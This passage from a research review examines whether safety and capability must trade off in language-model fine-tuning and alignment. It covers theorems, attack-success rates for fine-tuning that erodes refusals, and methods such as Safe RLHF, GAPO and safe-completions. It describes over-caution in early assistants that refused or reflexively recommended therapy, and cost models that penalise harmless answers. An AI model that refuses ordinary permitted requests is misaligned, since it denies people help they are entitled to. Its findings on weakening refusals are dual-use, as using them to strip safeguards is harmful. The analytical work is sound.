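Within each row, the settings and the number of examples were the same, so this is the clearest evidence that the choice of data matters. It also suggests that low-risk examples can leave Llama-3.1 mostly safe, which Guo and colleagues did not find. However, they trained all the weights, while Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which tends to weaken refusals less.

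With Wang and colleagues' new score, the attack success rate fell at every step from the first group to the fifth in 10 of 12 tests. The gradient ranking by He did so in one of six, and Guan's method in none. But the comparison is tilted towards the new score, which has to be calculated using a partly trained model. When the first model Wang and colleagues chose gave scores that predicted the damage poorly, they sometimes switched to another. They made no similar adjustment for the older methods.

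Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also sorted the data correctly for a larger Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, where the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 28.91% down to 2.00%.

Data and settings also seem to reinforce each other. With Qwen3-8B on Dolly, lower learning rates reduced the damage but left the groups in the same order. When the team trained all the weights at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the table, the ASR ranged only from 10.73% to 2.55%. An engineer could therefore use risky data with gentle settings, or harsher settings with well-chosen data, and lose little safety. The damage can't be divided into fixed shares for data and settings, because the effect of one depends on the other.

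### Similarity to the original safety training

The damage may depend on the earlier alignment data as well as the new data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed that refusals are more fragile when the safety examples used in alignment resemble the later task. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the team built its own aligned models from pretrained Llama-2. They added 5,000 safety examples to the training data, chosen from a pool of about 7,800 to be either as similar as possible to the later task or as different as possible.

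Before fine-tuning, both 7-billion-weight models gave harmful answers to about 7% of test prompts. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.67% for the model with similar safety data and 39.67% for the one with dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on the SAMSum dialogues, the rates were 39.00% and 35.67%, and the quality of the summaries was nearly the same. Models with less similar safety data gave harmful answers less often in all eight comparisons on these two tasks, across two model sizes and two amounts of safety data.

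The effect therefore looks real but small. It accounts for 5 of the roughly 38 points lost in the Alpaca comparison. Using the whole pool of safety examples had a larger effect, giving a rate of 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning data does more harm to safety when it resembles the safety training data, whereas Kim and colleagues suggested that the resemblance might help. Both could be right, because an example can resemble safety data in two ways. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix resembles a harmful request, and training on a full answer teaches the model to comply. A request that ends in a refusal also resembles safety data, but training on it strengthens refusals. A single similarity score for a whole dataset can't distinguish these two kinds of example.

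### When does a data effect become a trade-off?

A dataset that weakens refusals doesn't prove a trade-off, because other data might teach the same skill without the loss.

A made-up model with two weights shows the difference. Its output is *a* times the first input number plus *b* times the second. Both weights start at zero, and its refusals fail once *a* passes 0.02. The task is to output 1 for both (1, 1) and (0, 1). If a developer trains only on (1, 1), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at *a* = *b* = 0.5. The model then gets (1, 1) right but (0, 1) wrong, and its refusals fail. Training only on (0, 1) gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the model gets both inputs right and still refuses.

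If the correct output for (0, 1) is changed to 0.5, the only weights that fit both inputs are *a* = *b* = 0.5, so no choice of examples can teach the whole task and keep the refusals. This second case is the only one with a trade-off that better data can't remove.

He et al. came close to testing this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on different sets of 100 GSM8K maths problems and measured its accuracy on 500 other problems.

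| Training problems | Maths accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 0% |
| Random | 21.0% | 41.0% |
| Most similar to harmful data | 21.0% | 53.4% |
| Least similar to harmful data | 19.2% | 19.4% |

He and colleagues describe the three accuracies as similar, and conclude that the least similar problems are still helpful and much less harmful. But those problems improved accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for random ones, so the safer model may have learned less. The random and most similar sets make a cleaner comparison, because accuracy was equal and the ASR differed by 12 points. The higher ASR therefore came with no extra improvement in maths, although the ASR varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. None of the sets improved accuracy much, so the experiment can't show how much a large improvement in maths would reduce safety.

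Changing the answers while keeping the questions may work better. In their bar exam experiments, Joshi and colleagues showed that a model can learn a skill with less damage to its existing behaviour when it trains on its own answers, although safety was only a small part of what they measured.

Conflict between gradients doesn't prove a trade-off either, because it applies only to one step from one set of weights. *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* presents a method that looks for gradient directions likely to damage safety and adjusts training to avoid them. The resulting models were less harmful than those from standard fine-tuning and had a comparable test loss. If the conflict had been unavoidable, this adjustment should have made the task harder to learn.

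For some skills, safer data may be hard to find. Reducing over-refusal, for example, means getting the model to answer harmless requests that it currently refuses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on harmless answers to such requests can also weaken refusals of harmful ones. The behaviour the developer wants to change is close to the behaviour that must stay, and Chen and colleagues assume this kind of overlap in their theorems.

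## Do theorems show that capability must cost safety?

To prove that gaining capability must reduce safety, a theorem has to give a lower bound on the safety lost, a minimum that holds for any training recipe. The four theorems of Chen and colleagues all give upper bounds, which limit how much safety a model can lose but are compatible with it losing none.

### Penalties and distance limits

Chen and colleagues analyse two ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. In one, the developer adds safety examples to the training data and minimises

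L<sub>task</sub>(θ) + λ L<sub>safety</sub>(θ),

where L<sub>task</sub> is the average loss on the task's answers, L<sub>safety</sub> is the average loss on the safety examples, and λ sets how heavily the safety loss counts. In the other, the developer minimises the task loss alone but keeps the weights θ within a distance ε of the aligned model's weights, θ<sub>s</sub>.

The safety gap, G<sub>s</sub>, is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Suppose the response to a request in the safety data is a refusal with probability 0.95. Even a perfect predictor then has a loss of about 0.20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A model that refuses half the time has a loss of 0.69, so its safety gap is 0.49. The capability gap, G<sub>f</sub>, is the same measure for the task data.

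Theorem 1 lets the developer use substitute data in place of the original safety data:

G<sub>s</sub> = O(1/λ) + O(‖D̂ − D<sub>s</sub>‖) + O(E‖μ<sub>s</sub> − μ̂‖) + O(E D<sub>KL</sub>(μ<sub>s</sub> | μ̂)).

Here D<sub>s</sub> and μ<sub>s</sub> describe the prompts and answers in the original safety data, and D̂ and μ̂ those in the substitute data. O(·) means at most a constant times the quantity in brackets, ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and E averages over the original prompts. D<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when another is correct. If the substitute data matches the original exactly, only the 1/λ term remains, and it shrinks as the penalty grows.

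This guarantee can be very loose. The first term in the proof is 2*C*/λ, where *C* is the largest possible loss on a single answer. If a long answer can have a loss of 100 nats, the theorem permits a safety gap of 200 at λ = 1. Benign fine-tuning without safety examples corresponds to λ = 0, where Theorem 1 guarantees nothing, so it doesn't cover the experiments of Qi and colleagues that began the dispute.

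### Where the datasets disagree

Theorem 2 limits how much capability the safety penalty can cost:

G<sub>f</sub> ≤ λ Σ<sub>x</sub> D̂(x) D<sub>KL</sub>(μ̂(x) | μ<sub>f</sub>(x)).

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both datasets. D̂(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and μ̂(x) and μ<sub>f</sub>(x) are the answer probabilities in the safety data and the task data.

Suppose the only shared prompt asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and it makes up 10% of the safety data. The safety data refuse it with probability 0.95 and the task data with probability 0.05. The divergence is

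0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats.

With λ = 1, the capability gap is at most 1 × 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.265 nats. A gap that large would cut the probability of a typical correct answer by about 23%, for example from 0.50 to 0.38. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers on every task prompt and the safety data's answers on all others. The ideal model has no capability gap, and its only safety errors are on the shared prompts, where they raise its combined loss by exactly the right-hand side of the formula. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its loss can't be higher than the ideal model's. Its capability gap plus λ times its gap on the safety examples is therefore at most that right-hand side.

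When the two datasets share no prompts, both gaps must be zero for any positive λ, so the best model learns the whole task and reproduces the safety data perfectly. Chen and colleagues' second theorem therefore gives conditions under which there is no trade-off, although their title refers to fundamental trade-offs. Under their assumptions, the conflict arises only on prompts where the two datasets give different answers.

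Some loss is unavoidable on those prompts, but it can be much smaller than the bound. If the chemicals prompt also makes up 10% of the task data, the best compromise at λ = 1 is to refuse it half the time. The capability gap is then 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 0.05 nats, less than a fifth of the bound. If the prompt makes up 1% of the task data, the gap is about 0.017 nats. These losses occur under any training method because the developer has asked for two different answers to the same prompt.

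### What the realisability assumption hides

Chen and colleagues assume that the answer probabilities in each dataset are realisable, meaning some setting of the weights produces them. But their proof requires the stronger assumption that a single setting produces the task's answers on task prompts and the safety data's answers on all other prompts.

A hypothetical model whose only weight sets the same refusal probability for every prompt shows the difference. The safety data contain a harmful request that should be refused with probability 0.95, and the task data contain a maths question that should be refused with probability 0.05. The model can match either dataset on its own, so the assumption holds as written. The datasets share no prompts, so the bound is zero. But at λ = 1 the best this model can do is refuse every prompt with probability 0.5, which leaves a capability gap of 0.49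 nats.

The theorem is correct under the stronger assumption, but that assumption rules out any trade-off caused by limited capacity. This may be reasonable for a large model learning a narrow task, since aligned models already answer maths questions and refuse harmful requests, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

The theorem also counts prompts as shared only if they are identical. A question about killing a Python process and a request for help killing a person are different prompts, so they add nothing to the bound. In a real model, training on one could change the answer to the other, because both answers depend on the same weights.

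Another limitation is that Theorems 1 and 2 describe the best possible solution to the training problem, which a real run may never reach. They don't include the learning rate, the batch size or the path of training, so they can't be used to determine whether large steps break refusals, or whether a curved path does so under the fourth-power law in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

### What a distance limit guarantees

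Theorem 3 covers the developer who limits how far the weights move:

G<sub>s</sub>(θ) ≤ L<sub>s</sub>ε + G<sub>s</sub>(θ<sub>s</sub>).

L<sub>s</sub> is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change with distance inside the limit. If L<sub>s</sub> is 5 and ε is 0.02, the safety gap can grow by at most 0.1 nats. This bound formalises the idea of staying inside the safety basin, and it holds for every model within the limit, however the developer trained it.

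Theorem 4 concerns what the model can learn within the same limit:

G<sub>f</sub>(θ) ≤ G<sub>f</sub>(θ<sub>s</sub>) − ‖*g*‖²/(2L<sub>f</sub>).

Here *g* is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model, ‖*g*‖ is its length, and L<sub>f</sub> is an upper bound on how sharply the task loss curves. If ‖*g*‖ is 2 and L<sub>f</sub> is 10, the best model within the limit improves on the task by at least 0.2 nats.

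The proof gets that figure from a step of length ‖*g*‖/L<sub>f</sub>, here 0.2, so it works only if ε is at least 0.2. With ε = 0 the weights can't move, yet the formula still gives a guaranteed improvement above zero. For ε = 0.05, the same argument guarantees an improvement of about 0.09 nats.

After this correction, a tighter limit gives a stronger safety guarantee and a weaker capability guarantee. These guarantees bound only the largest possible loss of safety and the smallest possible gain on the task, so they don't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. If the model can learn the task by moving in directions that hardly affect refusals, the actual loss of safety may be close to zero.

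### The experiments used no refusals

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on the pretrained Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca and treated this training as its safety alignment, although Orca is general instruction data of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used for ordinary fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other datasets of 20,000 examples each and measured how much its loss on Orca rose. They did not count refusals, so the results show how much the model forgot general instruction data.

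With the penalty method, the choice of substitute data mattered as Theorem 1 would suggest. Two versions of Alpaca had the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older OpenAI model wrote them in the other. The GPT-4 version kept the loss on Orca lower at every positive λ, probably because GPT-4 also wrote Orca's answers. Using Orca itself worked best.

To test Theorem 2, they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and fine-tuned on different tasks. The capability gap was smallest for requests to edit code, which have little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. This ranking fits their account, but the theorem is about identical prompts, not prompts on similar subjects. The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, an edited program may repeat much of the original, which would make it easier to predict.

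Changing λ produced a trade-off curve in which lower task loss came with higher loss on Orca. Each point comes from a LoRA run that trained about 8.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the model, for three epochs. Another method might have reached a better combination of the two losses. A penalty on distance also kept the loss on Orca low, but the model learned less of the task than it did with the safety penalty.

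### A minimum cost for strong steering

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already proved a limit of the kind that Chen and colleagues' theorems lack. They studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. With *r* for the strength of the steering and P₀ for the original probability of a correct answer, their cap on the new probability P is

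P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) α(1 − ε)(1 + *k*²*r*²/2)].

Here ε is the total probability of all answers outside the few most likely ones, *k* measures how much noise the steering adds, and α is a number between 0 and 1, with smaller values making the cap looser. The Greek letters mean different things in Chen and colleagues' formulas.

Take P₀ = 0.8, α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and *k* = 0.4, which are plausible values given their measurements.

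| Steering strength *r* | Cap on the probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

Up to a strength of about 3.9, the cap is no lower than the original 0.8, so the theorem doesn't require any loss. At a strength of 10, it requires a loss of at least 0.3. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the steered behaviours, and correct answers fell only modestly.

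The proof assumes that steering adds random noise to the most likely answers on unrelated questions. The cap then holds with a probability of about 80% if ten answers are affected. Wolf and colleagues found roughly normal noise of this kind in their models. The noise depends on how strongly the model is steered, not on whether steering makes it safer. Accuracy also fell when Wolf and colleagues steered an aligned model towards harmful or racist behaviour. The theorem therefore describes the capability a model loses when its activations are forced in one direction, including when this makes the model less safe.

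They don't extend the result to fine-tuning, which makes many small changes and need not create the same noise.

### The angle between safety and capability

Capability lost in making a model safe is often called the alignment tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target, so that a method doesn't appear to lose less capability merely because it achieved less safety. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a full Pareto frontier from a geometric model.

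Young treats safety and a capability as two directions in a model's activations. Training shifts the activations by at most a distance B, and the gain in each goal is the part of the shift along its direction. If the angle between the directions is α, the largest safety gain Δ<sub>S</sub> for a given capability change Δ<sub>C</sub> is

Δ<sub>S</sub> = Δ<sub>C</sub> cos α + sin α √(B² − Δ<sub>C</sub>²).

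This frontier is exact within the model. Some shift reaches every point on it, and none goes beyond it. Young also defines a tax rate, which for one capability is cos² α. With B = 1, the formula gives:

| Angle | Tax rate | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest possible safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
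| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, because squaring removes the sign. But the largest safety gain improves capability at 60° and reduces it at 120°. Young describes 0° as the hardest case, where any safety gain requires a loss of capability. In the formula, however, safety and capability rise together at 0° and conflict completely at 180°.

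Some of the trade-off also comes from the limit B, which the developer chooses. At 90° with B = 1, a capability gain of 0.6 limits the safety gain to 0.8. Raising B to about 1.17 would allow a safety gain of 1 with the same capability gain. At any angle below 180°, some shift improves both goals. The frontier therefore gives the minimum loss for a fixed amount of change, but not for every possible way of training. Young notes that the geometry is local, and larger shifts might rotate the directions.

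Young also distinguishes overlap caused by limited space in the model from overlap in the tasks themselves. With 100 unrelated capabilities and activations of 4,096 numbers, chance overlap would add about 100/4,096, or 2.4 percentage points, to the tax rate. This addition would shrink in larger models with the same capabilities. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation may overlap however large the model is, because both depend on understanding the reader. Measuring the tax in models of increasing size would test this, but Young reports no experiments. In the mathematics, Young assumes this permanent overlap rather than proving that it exists.

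### Proofs that some safety is free

Other results suggest that safety can improve without a loss of capability. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the gradients of a safety loss and several capability losses, and remove from the safety gradient everything that lies along the capability gradients. They prove that the remainder gives the steepest safety improvement that leaves those capabilities unchanged to a first approximation.

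Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only capability gradient is (1, 0). Removing the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient leaves (0, 4). At a learning rate of 0.01, a step along this remainder lowers the safety loss by about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the full gradient, and doesn't change the capability loss at first order. Such a step exists unless the safety gradient is a linear combination of the capability gradients, which would be unusual with billions of weights and only a few capability losses.

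The guarantee applies to one small step and to the losses the developer chose to protect. Sun and colleagues say it is not global, and their results were mixed. In two-stage safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 51.94 to 63.96, close to the original 64.33. The MMLU score fell from 72.14 to 70.64.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) uses a stricter constraint. It requires the weight change Δ to satisfy Δ*K* = 0, where *K* contains a layer's inputs on general tasks. The layer then gives exactly the same outputs on those inputs, while its outputs on harmful requests can change. A nonzero Δ exists only if the inputs in *K* leave some directions of the input space unused, and the method preserves outputs on other inputs only to the extent that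 they resemble those in *K*.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), by contrast, states as a theorem that the safety and capability gradients generally point in opposing directions in highly capable models. Its argument is a verbal sketch in which capability comes from smoothing over data and safety comes from sharp exceptions that smoothing gradually removes. This may describe some models, but it doesn't rule out training steps like those of Sun and colleagues, which keep only the part of a safety gradient that doesn't conflict with capability.

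### When the conflict is built into the problem

For some problems, there is a strict lower bound on the loss that a safety rule adds. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives an example in which a clinician needs a model to recommend urgent care with a certain probability, but a safety rule caps that probability. If the correct probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.5, every permitted model has a loss at least 0.37 nats above the minimum. No training method can avoid this, because the rule forbids the correct answer. The proof assumes that the rule and the correct answer conflict, and derives only how much loss the conflict adds.

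*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) proves a minimum for a different quantity, the error that remains when people can convey only limited information about what they want. Suppose they have one of 1,024 equally likely aims, so specifying it takes 10 bits, and their feedback carries at most 4 bits. If any wrong guess counts as a complete error, the model must be wrong at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50% of the time. More labels help only if they convey more information about the aim. This limit on alignment does not involve capability.

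*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to an impossibility theorem about helpfulness and harmlessness. It models a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests, and an AI that gives both the same advice because it can't tell them apart. It proves that if the AI gives the defender enough information to find their best strategy in every game, the attacker can also find theirs in every game.

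This is because, in almost all of these games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that the attacker can do this and can solve anything the defender can. The theorem also matters only if the attacker couldn't have found the strategy without help, which depends on a widely believed conjecture about how hard such games are to solve.

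This proof doesn't involve fine-tuning, so it would apply equally to a perfectly trained model. It also rules out only maximal help. In another of the paper's examples, four situations are equally likely. The defender's choice decides who wins in two of them, and the attacker's choice decides in the other two. Each side wins half the time without advice, and still does if the AI reveals every situation to both sides. But if the AI reveals only the two situations in which the defender's choice matters, the defender wins 75% of the time, even though the attacker hears the same advice.

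## On which requests do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

In the theorem of Mattsson and colleagues, the AI gives attackers and defenders the same advice because it can't tell them apart. Chatbots face a similar problem with dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, locksmiths and burglars ask the same questions about locks, and a chatbot trained with a better method still couldn't tell which of them is asking.

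### A thousand people ask the same question

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same message asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and that 990 of them want to avoid an accident while 10 want to hurt someone. The model receives only the message, so everyone has the same chance of getting each reply. A full answer helps all 1,000 people, including the 10 malicious ones, and a refusal helps nobody. If the model refuses at random half the time, on average it fails 495 honest askers and still helps 5 malicious ones. No policy based on the message alone can give full answers to the 990 and nothing to the 10.

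The better policy depends on how much harm a malicious asker could do. If helping each of 990 honest askers is worth 1 and helping each of 10 malicious ones does *H* units of harm, answering everyone is worth 990 − 10*H*. That is better than refusing everyone as long as *H* is below 99. Someone who puts *H* at 20 will want the model to answer, and someone who puts it at 400 will want it to refuse. They may disagree about facts, such as whether the answer is easy to find elsewhere, or about how to weigh a rare injury against many small benefits. Optimisation can't settle that disagreement, though it can train the model to follow either policy.

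Information about who is asking can help even when more training can't. Suppose 495 of the honest askers could prove that they work in poison control, and no malicious asker could. A model that answered only people with proof would help as many honest askers as random refusals did, without also helping 5 malicious ones. The other honest askers would still be refused.

### Early attempts to teach both goals

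Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) measured the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which predict the better of two replies, and then trained the assistant on the preference models' scores.

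Preference models trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. The two datasets contained different conversations, so these results don't necessarily show a deep conflict. A rule such as "prefer the reply that does what the person asked" works when someone wants a recipe but fails when they want help robbing a bank. A model can get both right if it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

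Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both goals. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, much of the tension they measured came from the limits of small models.

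Some of their early assistants also recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The team traced this over-caution partly to its own data. Because the workers had picked the more harmful reply, models learned from the data what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. They could easily score well by replying "I can't answer that." Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

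*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two goals more fully. Crowdworkers ranked replies to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall ranking. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference data therefore seems to come from asking people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness together.

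The team trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *C* on the harmlessness data, with positive costs for harmful replies. Training then aimed to

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0,

where E is an average over prompts and replies, and *d* adjusts how strict the limit is. The program adds a penalty of λ times the cost. It raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers λ once the model complies.

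Three rounds of this training reduced a 7-billion-weight Alpaca model's rate of harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's test prompts. The human ratings imply that people would find the final model's reply more helpful than the original's about 89% of the time and more harmless about 80% of the time. The method also did better than seven fixed weightings of *R* and *C*. However, the original model had plenty of room to improve on both goals, because it gave harmful replies to about half the prompts.

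Errors in the cost model can create conflicts that the requests don't contain. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons has to rate one reply as worse even when both are harmless. In two of the paper's examples, Dai's cost model gave safe replies scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which count as unsafe. Training against such scores teaches a model to avoid harmless answers. The examples may be unusual, but Dai and colleagues found that their cost models misclassified about 4% to 15% of replies.

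A limit on the average cost can also hide serious failures. Nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with stricter conditions, such as a high-confidence safety guarantee.

### Combining gradients that conflict

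Several newer methods look for training steps that improve both goals. One is GAPO, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its helpfulness rises fastest when they move in the direction (4, 3), while its harmlessness rises fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of a proposed step with each of these gradients measures how fast the step improves the corresponding goal.

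| Way of combining the gradients | Step direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.6, 1.8) | +11.8 | −0.2 |
| Shortest weighted average (MGDA) | (−0.4, 0.8) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Same, after scaling both gradients to length 1 (GAPO) | (0, 0.6) | +1.8 | +0.36 |

The helpfulness gradient is five times as long as the harmlessness gradient, so it dominates their plain average and the model becomes less harmless. MGDA, an older method, uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which improves both goals equally. GAPO scales the gradients first. It also improves both goals, but it gives a larger improvement to the goal with the longer gradient, which often has more room to improve.

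If the gradients were (4, 3) and (−0.8, −0.6), they would point in opposite directions. The shortest average would be zero, and no small step could improve both goals. Such a model is called Pareto stationary. It may not be on the frontier, because a better model could exist further away.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with several methods and tested the results on about 8,200 prompts. Higher numbers are better in every column.

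| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

GAPO's model beat the Safe RLHF model on all three measures, but the comparison may overstate GAPO's advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral had almost met Safe RLHF's cost limit before training began, so the limit would have done little to make it more harmless. A stricter limit might have narrowed the gap. The scores also came from the reward and cost models that the team had used in training, although GAPO also came out ahead in a GPT-4o evaluation on separate prompts.

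GAPO has since scored lower than a newer method in a similar comparison. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods which never let either goal get worse can stop at a poor compromise. Their method tolerates a temporary loss on one goal if the others gain enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model gave it 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. These gaps are fairly small, given that scores varied by about two points between prompts, but separate reward models also scored the new method higher on both goals.

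These results show that earlier models gave up more of one goal than they had to, but not that the trade-off has disappeared. In the Mistral experiment, the model trained only for helpfulness was still more helpful than GAPO's, and the model trained only for harmlessness, which refused most prompts, was more harmless than GAPO's.

For one pair of goals, we can calculate a limit that no method can pass. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the roughly 93,000 pairs, so the two goals ranked those pairs in opposite orders and no method can satisfy both goals on them.

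For every pair of summaries, the team scored each goal from 0 to 1 by how strongly the model favoured the summary that was better for that goal. The two scores always add up to 1 when the goals conflict on a pair, and their total can approach 2 when the same summary is better for both. If 60% of the test pairs also conflict, the average total can't exceed 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

The RACO method learns directly from the pairs, without a reward model. It starts from a weighted average of the gradients, with weights chosen by the developer, and adds a correction for the goal that would gain least. A cap on the correction stops a low-priority goal from dominating the update. In Qwen3-4B, RACO raised the scores for both quality and shortness, while two older methods generally raised the more heavily weighted score and lowered the other. Any rise in RACO's total score must have come from pairs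 on which the goals agreed.

RACO also gave a better overall trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in small Qwen and Gemma models, but its advantage varied between comparisons. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, chose RACO's answers 78.92% of the time in one comparison and 43.37% in another. The reported percentages fit a test with 83 prompts, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful.

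### Judging the answer instead of the asker

The 1,000 people who asked about chemicals could get something between a full answer and a refusal, such as a short warning about what to keep apart. If the warning gives honest askers 90% of the benefit of a full answer and malicious ones 20% of the help, its value is 0.9 × 990 − 0.2 × 10*H*, or 891 − 2*H*. That is better than a full answer if *H* is above about 12, and better than a refusal if *H* is below about 445. The people who put *H* at 20 and at 400 disagreed about whether to answer or refuse, but both would prefer the warning.

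OpenAI used this idea in training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) begins with a weakness in the company's earlier model o3. The model gave technical details about igniting a firework material when the request sounded like a textbook exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details. Wording is a poor guide to intent because a malicious user can also phrase a request as an exercise.

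Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. One model scores its helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

In an invented example that multiplies helpfulness by harmlessness, a full but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

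OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these differ in many ways besides their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy judged the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe completions | Refusal model more helpful | Safe-completion model more helpful |
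|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In a larger test with about 9,000 prompts, graded by a model, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The matched safe-completion model was also safer on dual-use prompts, but about equally safe on malicious ones, with slightly more failures on malicious requests for illicit help. GPT-5's improvement on malicious prompts may therefore be largely due to its other differences from o3.

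The grader scored helpfulness only for safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2. On malicious prompts, the matched safe-completion model scored more than a point higher, but it could have done so without giving people what they asked for.

Another test used 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The matched safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

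Some honest users still get less help than they need. GPT-5 declined to give exact figures even for the textbook-style fireworks question, and instead suggested consulting manufacturers' data and a licensed technician. That is adequate for most people, but less so for a professional who needs the calculation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the model's existing refusals but changing how the model explains them and what it offers instead.

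Recent evidence suggests that models still handle unclear requests badly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security expert who asks for code to analyse software vulnerabilities. A model could ask for evidence of authorisation, but it may instead refuse a professional or help an intruder. The team tested four models on 91 deliberately difficult prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well, and another 13.5% did so partly. These figures don't separate over-refusal from unsafe help or other failures.

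Measures that preserve refusals can also increase over-refusal, as the best settings of Kim and colleagues may have done.

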